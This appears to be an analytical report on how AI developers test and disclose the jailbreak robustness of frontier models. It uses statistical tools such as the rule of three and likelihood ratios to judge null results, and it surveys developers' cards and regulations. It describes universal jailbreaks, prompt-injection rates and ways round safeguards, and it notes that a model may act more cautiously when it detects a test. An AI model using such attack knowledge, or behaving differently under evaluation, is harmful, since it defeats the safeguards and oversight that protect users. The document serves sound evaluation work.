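| 0% (GPT-5.6 Sol, after fixes) | CyberGym tasks solved with one known jailbreak | The model and its blocking safeguards |
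| 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | Fixed jailbreak prompts that the model refused | The model alone |

The comparison within Anthropic's test is much stronger than any comparison across the rows. Each model faced the same attacker and tasks, and Fable 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8, so its lower completion rate is almost certainly due to its safeguards. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop most attempts by this attacker.

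SC Media gives more precise figures of 5.4% for Fable 5 and 56.6% for Opus 4.8. However, it quotes Anthropic as describing the tasks as mostly simple and "not representative of real cyber usage". Some only required encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic added that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. The 5% may therefore overstate how often this attacker would succeed at serious tasks, which the test didn't measure directly.

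Anthropic reported both kinds of measurement for Fable 5.1, and perfect recall on a fixed set didn't mean that every attack would fail. The classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's recall test, but Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of its 100 dual-use questions and none of its 100 harmful ones.

### How the definitions changed in newer cards

Anthropic's main claim has changed since June. In the Fable 5 card and the statement that followed, the company emphasized that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. When it brought the model back, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". In the same post, it proposed grading universality by degree, calling this "breadth of capability gain". This is one of four factors in the severity scale that Anthropic detailed soon afterward. The others are how much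 the attacker gains, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to find.

In the September card, Anthropic reports that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. The old categories handled partial successes such as UK AISI's badly, and the new scale describes them better. It also accounts for output quality, so a jailbreak scores lower if an expert has to sort the few good answers from many bad ones.

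The September card's claim of "no critical severity jailbreak" is weaker than the June card's claim of "no universal jailbreak". Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives the attacker a lot of extra ability. A jailbreak that unblocked every cyber task but took specialists months to find might not qualify. There is no sign that Anthropic changed the wording to hide such a jailbreak, and Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5.1.

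Anthropic also changed its automated test by removing two tasks, adding seven, improving the isolation of the test environment and switching to a newer model for detecting reward hacking. The September results therefore aren't comparable with the 5% from June. Anthropic reran the test on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with eight runs per model, which gives the new scores a proper baseline. On the revised test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

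OpenAI now puts more emphasis on longer tasks. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it claims that the model is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", meaning long sequences of turns and actions. But OpenAI chose the 91.5% refusal rate for its announcement, which doesn't measure how often an attacker could get Astra to finish a long task.

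## How much effort was spent and what a null result shows

A null result means that testers found no successful attack. How much it proves depends partly on how hard they tried, and developers report this effort in units that are hard to compare.

| Unit | Example | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 100,000 in Fable 5's public bounty | How many people made them and how much they differed |
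| Working hours | 74 hours by Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1 | The testers' skill and tools |
| Calendar time | More than a month by four firms on GPT-5.6 | How many people worked, and for how much of that time |
| Computing time | Over 700,000 GPU-hours on GPT-5.6 | How many different ideas the search tried |

The public bounty had drawn its 100,000 attempts by June 5, 2026, four days before Fable 5's launch. Anthropic believes they took on the order of 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks. Each worked on a single task, among the simpler and more dual-use ones, and depended on reworking that task. The private competition against Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

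A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person. Spread over 100,000 attempts, it averages 36 seconds each, so many of the attempts were probably small variations on one that had just failed.

Specialists who worked more slowly got further. Trajectory Labs got the Opus 4.8 stand-in to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, using a method it had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards and adapted to the launch version in five days. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but they didn't work on other tasks. It then spent roughly five more days applying a published jailbreaking method and found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established techniques on a ransomware task and failed.

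### What 700,000 GPU-hours bought

OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which is equivalent to running 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for about a month. The search combined several automated methods, including reinforcement learning.

The search found the jailbreak whose success rate on CyberGym fell from 10% to 0% after OpenAI's fixes. That null result covers only the jailbreak the fixes were meant to stop. To learn how hard it would be to find another, OpenAI would have to repeat the search on the fixed system, and its card doesn't report a second search of that size.

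UK AISI's testers often needed only hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. They may have attacked different versions, and the card gives no CyberGym scores for their jailbreaks. Still, a reader who saw only the GPU-hours would probably have expected the safeguards to hold up much better against a few skilled people.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI estimates 200,000 GPU-hours. The estimate covers only one part of the automated red-teaming, and within that part it counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking models and their helpers. OpenAI also had more efficient attackers by then, so each GPU-hour accomplished more. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI tested Astra less than a third as hard.

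### The rule of three

Attempts are the easiest unit to turn into a statistical statement. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that n attempts all fail is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

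p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three applies when none of n attempts succeeds. If the true success rate were higher than 3/n, that result would occur less than 5% of the time. This is slightly different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on what was known before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on interpreting trials in which nothing went wrong.

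For the 2,000 private submissions, the upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the true rate were that high, 100,000 later attempts would produce about 150 successes.

The same calculation works for the other null results, as long as the unit is clear.

| Null result | Number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gray Swan's automated attacker got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 | 24 scenarios | 11.7% of scenarios |
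| The same attacker got no useful answer to a harmful question | 100 questions | 3.0% of questions |
| Nobody succeeded in the private Fable 5 competition | 2,000 submissions | 0.15% of submissions |
| Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the public bounty | 100,000 attempts | 0.003% of attempts |

The first two bounds come from tests that Anthropic reported in September, and they apply to scenarios and questions rather than attempts. An automated attacker can make many attempts within one scenario, so 11.7% can't be compared with 0.15%.

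The private competition also can't show that Fable 5 was harder to break than the Opus 4.8 stand-in. In the public bounty, 2 of about 100,000 attempts succeeded. At that rate, 2,000 attempts would produce no successes 96% of the time. Even if attempts on Fable 5 succeeded ten times as often, the private competition would still have had no successes about two times in three.

### Why attempts aren't independent

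All these bounds assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in red-teaming. One person's attempts tend to reuse a few ideas. If a classifier recognizes one of these ideas, it may block every version of it, and 50 failures then provide little more information than one.

Statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

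Here m is the average number of attempts in a group, such as those by one person, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (they all succeed or fail together). Anthropic's card doesn't give the number of people in the private competition, but suppose 80 people made 25 submissions each. With a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 submissions would be as informative as about 590 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.15% to 0.5%. With a correlation of 1, they would be as informative as 80, and the bound would be 3.7%. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a null result less informative than the raw count suggests.

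Automated testing can produce many attempts from a single request. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* generated hundreds of thousands of attempts from 7,826 harmful requests, an average of at least 25 per request. The number of requests is a better guide to such a study's coverage than the number of attempts.

A developer can make the same mistake when reporting a rate. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but counted prompts rather than individual responses. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

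Targets also differ in difficulty. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with a set of known prompt injections, and OpenAI reports an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. The real figure for 100 attempts is probably lower because some scenarios are much easier than others, and attacks on the easy ones tend to succeed in the first few tries.

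A tester who learns which wording almost worked has a better chance on the next attempt, and so does anyone the tester tells. A long run of failures may therefore come just before a success, as it usually does when people are solving a difficult problem.

### The cost of the first reusable jailbreak

A success rate is useful when each success requires new attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each success unblocks only one task, someone with 50 tasks will need about 50,000 attempts.

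A low success rate can be misleading when a jailbreak is reusable. Suppose 99,999 attempts fail and the next one produces a universal jailbreak. The success rate is 0.001%, but the person who found the jailbreak can use it on almost every task, and so can anyone who gets a copy. For this kind of attack, the time, money and skill needed to find the first jailbreak matter more than the success rate.

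Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their goals roughly in terms of how much effort an attack should take. Anthropic doesn't expect Fable 5's classifiers to be perfectly robust, but expects them to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

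The rule of three also applies to time. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate per hour of work, then 1,000 hours without one rule out, at the 95% level, an average of less than about 330 hours per jailbreak. By the same calculation, Trajectory Labs' 74 hours on Fable 5.1 rule out an average of less than about 25 hours of that firm's work per jailbreak.

Both numbers are small compared with the hours people spend trying to jailbreak a popular product. If a universal jailbreak took 330 hours to find on average, 1,000 people who each tried for one hour would find about three. Assuming a constant rate of success also makes a null result look more informative than it is, because people need time to learn how the safeguards behave. A project that needs 100 hours of preparation will almost never succeed in its first 74, even if the safeguards are easy to break after that.

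The hours also aren't equivalent, because someone with better tools than the bounty participants had could accomplish as much in one hour as they could in many.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

The rule of three gives a limit on the success rate. It doesn't show how much more confident a reader should become that a system is safe. Kaur, at APIsec Research Labs, addresses this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the system has an unacceptably high harm rate, p₁. Under the other, it has a lower, acceptable rate, p₀. The likelihood ratio for n clean trials is:

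likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety.

Suppose the unacceptable failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is half that, 0.05%. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all 520 is 0.77 times as likely to do so at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would therefore lower the chance of the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to about 43%.

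The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to reach a chosen ratio, τ:

n ≥ ln(τ) / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]

For rare harms, this is approximately −ln(τ) / (p₁ − p₀). Kaur calculates the following sample sizes, again assuming that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one.

| Reduction in the odds that the system is unsafe | p₁ = 1% | p₁ = 0.1% | p₁ = 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
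| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Existing benchmarks are large enough to be informative about a harm that occurs 1% of the time, and Kaur thinks critics who call them nearly worthless go too far. A harm that is ten times rarer requires a test about ten times larger. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most anyone could reasonably run, and estimates that a clean result can't halve the odds when the harm's rate is below about 0.0014%.

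The factor a developer should aim for depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a factor of 100. At a 0.01% harm rate, reaching that factor takes 92,097 clean and independent trials. The Fable 5 public bounty had about that many attempts, but they weren't independent.

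The results also depend on the acceptable rate chosen, because it is hard to distinguish a system from one that fails half as often. If the acceptable rate were a tenth of the unacceptable one rather than half, halving the odds of a 1% harm rate would take 77 clean prompts instead of 138. For rare harms, the evidence would still be weak. Even compared with a system that never fails, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of only 0.59 against a harm rate of 0.1%.

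Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favor the safer of the two systems being compared, because the riskier one should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the safer one two or three times. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a clean benchmark can outweigh a working jailbreak.

Whether a system can be made to do something at all is a separate question, and often the more relevant one for a universal jailbreak. Here, a successful attack is much stronger evidence than a clean benchmark result. If testers reproduce a jailbreak and their procedure gives a false alarm 1% of the time, their finding increases the odds that the jailbreak is real by a factor of about 100. A clean benchmark result hardly changes those odds, because a system with a rare weakness would usually pass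 too.

### Why a skilled team's failure can mean more

The likelihood ratio works equally well when each trial is a whole red-teaming campaign rather than a fixed prompt. In that case, p₁ is the chance that the campaign would break a weak system, and p₀ is the chance that it would break a strong one.

In Kaur's example, a skilled team would succeed against a weak system 90% of the time and against a strong one 10% of the time, so a failure is nine times as likely if the system is strong. A fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence that the harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The team's failure is more informative than a single prompt's because a team that adapts its attack for days would usually find a way into a weak system, while a single benchmark prompt would probably fail anyway.

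The team also has to be much less successful against strong systems than against weak ones. If it would break weak systems 90% of the time and strong ones 85% of the time, one failed campaign gives a ratio of only 0.67. Five failed campaigns by such a team would together be weaker evidence than one by the first team.

Kaur warns that an adaptive campaign, in which an expert bases each message on the last reply, counts as one trial even if it contains 100 messages. A second trial would require a different person to start from the beginning, with no information from the first.

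Counted this way, the number of trials behind a release is very small. Four private firms tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. If the firms were equally skilled and worked independently, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 53% on the chance that a fifth firm would succeed. The result is good evidence that each firm's chance of success was below 90%, since at that rate all four would fail only once in 10,000 cases. It is weaker evidence against a 50% chance, because all four would then fail about 6% of the time.

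Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrative. To estimate the real value of the 90% figure, testers need a positive control, a system known to be vulnerable on which they can check that their method works. Without one, nobody can tell whether a null result came from strong safeguards or weak attackers.

Anthropic's automated attacker completed most of its tasks on Opus 4.8, so its failures on Fable 5 can't be due simply to a poor attacker. This makes the Opus 4.8 result a fairly good control. The bounty had no comparable control, but Anthropic could have created one by giving some participants older safeguards without telling them and counting how many participants broke them.

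A firm's past success against similar safeguards can serve as a partial control for a null result. In June, Trajectory Labs had produced the Firefox exploit on the stand-in with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. It later worked on Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, making more than 6,500 requests, and got no working end-to-end exploit from that model alone. Anthropic also reports that 10a Labs ran over 6,700 automated and manual prompts without getting anything that could be turned into a weapon. Trajectory Labs' null result is probably more informative because the firm had already broken similar safeguards, although its September tasks may have been harder.

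### Where the assumptions fail

The most serious problem with applying these formulas to jailbreaks is that they treat success as random, with a fixed rate. That reasonably describes ordinary users who occasionally run into a harmful response. But an attacker looks for the weakest point and keeps using it, so the success rate can go from almost zero to almost 100% in a day without any change to the system. Kaur recognizes that adaptive attacks might not follow the same mathematics and considers this the most important open question about the results.

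A null result also covers only the kinds of attack that testers tried. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, because the queries came mostly from ordinary users. Testing that would require a large collection of real attack attempts, and Kaur believes none is publicly available. AI companies presumably have many such attempts in their logs.

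Grading errors also weaken a null result. If a grader notices only half of all successful attacks, 2,000 submissions with no recorded success provide about as much evidence as 1,000 graded accurately, and the upper bound on the success rate doubles to 0.3%. Developers can catch some missed successes by checking a sample of the apparent failures by hand, though they more often check the apparent successes.

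The model may also behave differently when an interaction looks like a test. If it is more cautious with testers than with real attackers, a control measured on another model will make the null result look stronger than it is. This affects the model's own refusals more than separate classifiers, because there is no obvious reason for a classifier to treat the same message differently when a tester sends it.

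The arithmetic is still useful despite these problems. Most of them raise the upper bound, so 3/n is best read as the lowest upper bound that a clean result could justify. If 3/n is already unacceptably high, a more careful analysis is unlikely to help.

### What a fully described null result supports

The claim "no successful jailbreaks" is much more useful when readers know how hard testers tried, what access they had and what counted as success. For the private Fable 5 competition, a careful version would be that verified participants without API access made 2,000 submissions over a short period and completed none of the assigned tasks. If the submissions were independent, fewer than about 0.15% of similar ones would succeed. This supports the view that people with those tools will usually fail, but it is weak evidence about whether a patient expert with an API account would fail.

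Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to produce a working exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability and got none using Fable 5.1 alone. So a specialist firm will probably need more than two weeks of one person's time to get such an exploit without help from another model. Anthropic doesn't specify how much the testers could see of the classifiers, so it is harder to say how someone with more feedback would do.

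The Astra card omits how long the four firms worked. Its description would fit either a week of part-time testing or two months of full-time testing, and a null result from the longer effort would be far more reassuring. OpenAI words another null result in the card more carefully. In a test of whether Astra would attack parts of its test environment that it had no permission to touch, it never did, but OpenAI says this "provides limited evidence about other tasks" because the test covered only two planted services in unusually hard challenges.

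Even the best-documented null result shows only that finding a jailbreak probably takes people like the testers longer than they spent. Whether that is enough protection depends on how quickly the developer can respond. Anthropic promises to update its defenses quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. If finding one takes experts a month and Anthropic can block it within a day, attackers will have a working jailbreak only a small part of the time. But if the person who finds it keeps it secret and Anthropic's monitoring misses it, a month of work could give them unrestricted use for much longer.

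## How disclosure differs between developers and what standards require

Developers differ in how much they publish about version, scope, access, success criteria, effort and fixes. The table covers three release documents: Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). It also includes Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers that release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Meta and xAI documents describe older models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October 2026, and xAI (now SpaceXAI) has since released Grok 4.5.

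A dash means only that the table makes no claim on that point. It isn't evidence that the developer did no testing.

| Developer and model | Version | Scope | Access | Success criterion | Effort and fixes | Short reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Public version, plus one without guardrails for vetted defenders | Jailbreak tests for cyber, chemical and biological harm | Independent outside testing | Google's own severity grading | – | Clear structure, but "Gemini 4" can mean several systems |
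| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Risk rated before and after mitigations | The risk areas in Meta's framework | – | Remaining risk "moderate or lower" | Meta reports that it validated its mitigations | The release decision depends on the mitigations |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Underlying model in-house, early checkpoint for outsiders | Several areas, mainly catastrophic risk | Outsiders tested before work on the model ended | The model answers a request it would have refused | – | The in-house jailbreak test is a light one |
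| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Model trained without cyberattack material | Cyber | – | Score on a hacking test | Material removed from training | Measures ability, not resistance to jailbreaks |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro | – | – | – | – | – | An outside test is the better guide |

### Google's cards and reports

According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, the company publishes full evaluation results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, so someone who reads only the card may miss the red-teaming. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* labels its content safety results as automated evaluations, "not human evaluation or red teaming", and gives them as percentage changes rather than scores. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the safety policies and evaluation method. The label stops readers from mistaking the results for measures of resistance to attack, but a small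 improvement means little without the original score.

The Argon report is more useful. In it, Google spends eight pages (55 to 62) on safeguards against misuse and treats coverage separately from adversarial robustness. Coverage tests usually check whether safeguards react to the kinds of request they should block, and robustness tests check whether a jailbreak gets past them. Before giving the results, Google also explains how it grades a jailbreak's severity.

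The two kinds of test differ in scope. The coverage section includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while the robustness section addresses cybersecurity and chemical and biological harm. Google also assesses the risk that people will use Argon for harmful manipulation, but the chapter on misuse safeguards has no section on it. A claim that Argon resists jailbreaks should therefore specify which harms it applies to.

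A red-teaming claim should also name the version tested. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). It released the model generally about two weeks later, with added protections. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes these as three layers that work in real time. One analyzes the request and the conversation, another uses components inside the model to catch inputs that only look harmless, and the last monitors the model's reasoning and can end the conversation. If a Fairwind user gets an exploit from Argon, that doesn't show that any of these layers failed.

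Punto Informatico also reports that Argon followed planted instructions in only 0.7% of prompt injection tests, but doesn't break the figure down by surface.

*Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 29 that a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to cyber defenders first. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists its Gemini cards by date and has none for Carbon between the October 13 and November 5 entries. Google may have documented Carbon elsewhere, but the Argon results may not apply to it.

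Google has also faced criticism from Mowshowitz for not naming the outside organizations that tested Gemini 3 Pro. He argued that if the testers were known, they could at least confirm the basic facts at release, even if their full reports took longer.

### What Meta's and xAI's claims depend on

Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the "high risk" threshold in Meta's framework before mitigations. The company released the model because it judged that the mitigations reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. As with Fable 5, the case for release therefore depends on how well the company tested its safeguards.

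Meta has also reused safeguards from one model to the next. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) argues that the new model might amplify existing abilities but doesn't create new kinds of risk, so the mitigations for Muse Spark are still adequate. It cites the model's high refusal rates on benchmarks of hazardous chemistry and biology as evidence. Those rates are weaker evidence of how the model handles jailbreaks than of how it handles undisguised requests.

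When it introduced these reports, Meta promised to disclose "where our evaluations fell short, and how we closed those gaps". Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) discloses that a follow-up analysis found evidence of an impact on the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations. Meta says none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision. They were mostly outside evaluations whose materials were public, which Meta thinks may have contributed to the impact.

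xAI's description of its jailbreak test is short but includes a success criterion. The company applied a set of single-message jailbreak templates to Grok 4.20 and measured whether they made the model answer requests it would previously have refused. It reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even under attack.

A criterion like this is informative only alongside the model's ordinary refusal rate. Suppose one model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, and a jailbreak gets it to answer 10 of them. Another model refuses only 50 of the 100, and the jailbreak gets it to answer 5 of those. The jailbreak overcomes 10% of refusals in both models, but the first ends up answering 10 harmful requests and the second 55. xAI reports both ordinary refusal results and results under attack, so readers can see this difference.

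The bigger limitation is that the templates use only one message. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed frontier models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently and exposed different failures. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, but Anthropic's self-harm tests showed a similar gap between single requests and conversations.

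xAI also gave outside evaluators an early checkpoint for coverage testing and for red-teaming the boundary between what Grok answers and what it refuses. This may have been a more demanding test than the templates, but a reader would need to know what xAI changed afterward to apply the results to the released model.

### When a developer publishes little

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven developers had reported about dangerous capabilities. For biology and chemistry, its *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten reported evaluations and a high level of detail for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, and "None" for DeepSeek R1.

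DeepSeek tested R1's safety either before its January 2025 release or soon afterward. In September 2025 it published a paper on R1 in *Nature*, with a safety assessment that included jailbreak attacks. The company rated R1's own safety as moderate compared with other leading models, and better when combined with DeepSeek's separate risk control system. The earlier lack of published results therefore didn't prove that DeepSeek had done no testing, but people who downloaded R1 in January had to decide how to use it without this information.

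Outside tests can fill some of these gaps. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested DeepSeek's later V4-Pro model and found that one fixed attack string worked on many different requests.

FAR.AI has also compared several developers' models using one method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimates what finding one would cost an attacker using FAR.AI's automated toolkit. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This comparison is fairer than any between two companies' cards because it uses the same criterion and attacker for every model. However, the costs apply only to FAR.AI's toolkit, and a skilled person might find a universal jailbreak for less.

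### Why open weights are different

Classifiers, monitoring and account bans protect a model only while the developer hosts it. They are not part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, which is in the weights. But a user can weaken or remove the model's tendency to refuse without a jailbreak, by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples).

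Red-teaming the hosted version of an open-weight model shows how the developer's own service handles misuse, which matters because many people will use the service rather than run the model themselves. Red-teaming the model with clever prompts, without the service's safeguards, covers slightly more of the risk, but neither test shows what a determined person could do after fine-tuning the model.

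FAR.AI points out that a developer can't patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so a shared jailbreak keeps working on them indefinitely. The developer can fix only its hosted service and the next version. With a closed model, the developer can block a jailbreak for everyone within days. "All findings were mitigated" is therefore a much weaker claim about an open model if testers find the next jailbreak after release.

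For an open model, the more relevant test is to remove the refusals and then measure how dangerous the model is. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, by fine-tuning them to be as capable as it could make them at harmful biology and cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* applies those worst-case estimates to two later models, on the grounds that OpenAI built them from gpt-oss without additional biology or cybersecurity data. That is a better reason to reuse the estimates than a shared product name, because it addresses what could have made the new models more dangerous. But the estimates depend on how good OpenAI's fine-tuning was, and outsiders may later find better methods.

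### Moonshot's filtered training data

A developer can also try to make the weights themselves less useful to attackers. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

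This kind of safeguard remains in place after someone downloads the model. Fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing, but removing refusals doesn't teach it something it never learned. An attacker would also have to collect suitable material and train the model on it, which takes more skill and money than removing refusals.

The filtering had a fairly small effect. It doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still scored far above its predecessor, so users who upgraded got a much better hacking assistant. General programming skill probably explains much of the improvement, because a model that understands software well can work out a good deal about attacking it. Moonshot can't remove that skill without ruining the product.

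To find out how durable the filtering is, testers would have to fine-tune the model on cyberattack material and record how much data and computing it takes to get back to 90.5%. If a weekend of work were enough, the filtering would mainly stop casual misuse.

Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4 (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Outsiders who tested Kimi in the twelve days before then could use only a hosted version. Their results may still describe Moonshot's service accurately, but they give little idea of what people can do with the downloaded model.

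### What laws and standards require

The table shows whether four sets of rules require or recommend publishing the details a reader needs. Only the California law is binding in itself.

| Rule or standard | Scope | Access | Success criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Public summary, with details for the regulator | Details for the regulator | Details for the regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Public summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Only how far outside evaluators were involved | No specific duty |
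| STREAM | Recommended for chemical and biological capability tests | Recommends naming the version and active safeguards | Recommended |
| Evaluation Cards | Recommended for each evaluation | Records whether the developer or an outsider reported the result | Recommended |

The legal duty behind the Code comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The documentation must explicitly include a detailed description of red teaming. But it is for the authorities, so a developer can comply fully without telling the public who attacked the model or for how long. These requirements still apply if the developer releases the model's weights.

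The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model that describes how they ran and scored their evaluations and what access and resources they gave the testers. They must publish a version of the report only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and that version needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and mitigations. Developers may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign, though the Act still applies to Meta.

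California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release such a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A statement that two outside firms tested the model for biological and cyber risks might satisfy this last requirement. The law doesn't specifically require developers to disclose how many hours the firms worked, what access they had or what counted as a jailbreak.

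SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that wrote "no successful jailbreaks" after its testers had found several serious ones could be violating the law, while leaving out how briefly the testers had tried would probably carry less legal risk. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in 2027.

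The voluntary standards call for more detail, but they are designed mainly for capability tests and benchmarks. Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues developed STREAM in 2025 with advice from 23 experts, initially for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, developers should report how a test relates to a real threat, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, how they graded the answers and how humans performed. A developer that followed it closely would give a clear account of what its model can do, but could still leave out how many days people had spent attacking the biology classifiers.

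*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record for evaluation results, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who work with evaluations. The record traces every score back through the benchmark family, benchmark, subset of questions and scoring rule. The format deliberately allows partly completed cards. Software fills in most of each card from existing databases, because developers have rarely kept up with forms they must complete by hand.

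The team applied the format to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported comparable results, the results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Some information missing from the databases may appear in the original documents. The disagreement between organizations is harder to dismiss and is a good reason to be cautious about a robustness score that only the developer has reported.

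Evaluation Cards would suit a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, such as the one OpenAI used to compare GPT-6 Astra with older models, but would suit a human red-teaming campaign less well. If four experts spend a month changing their approach after every failure, their work has no fixed subset of questions, and the most important facts are their skill, time and access. A reporting standard for red-teaming would need separate fields for these facts, for the version each finding applied to, and for whether anyone had retested it.

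### The Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute also grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. AI experts rated nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including six indicators for risk assessment and ten for information sharing. The institute uses the US grading system, in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall |
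|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
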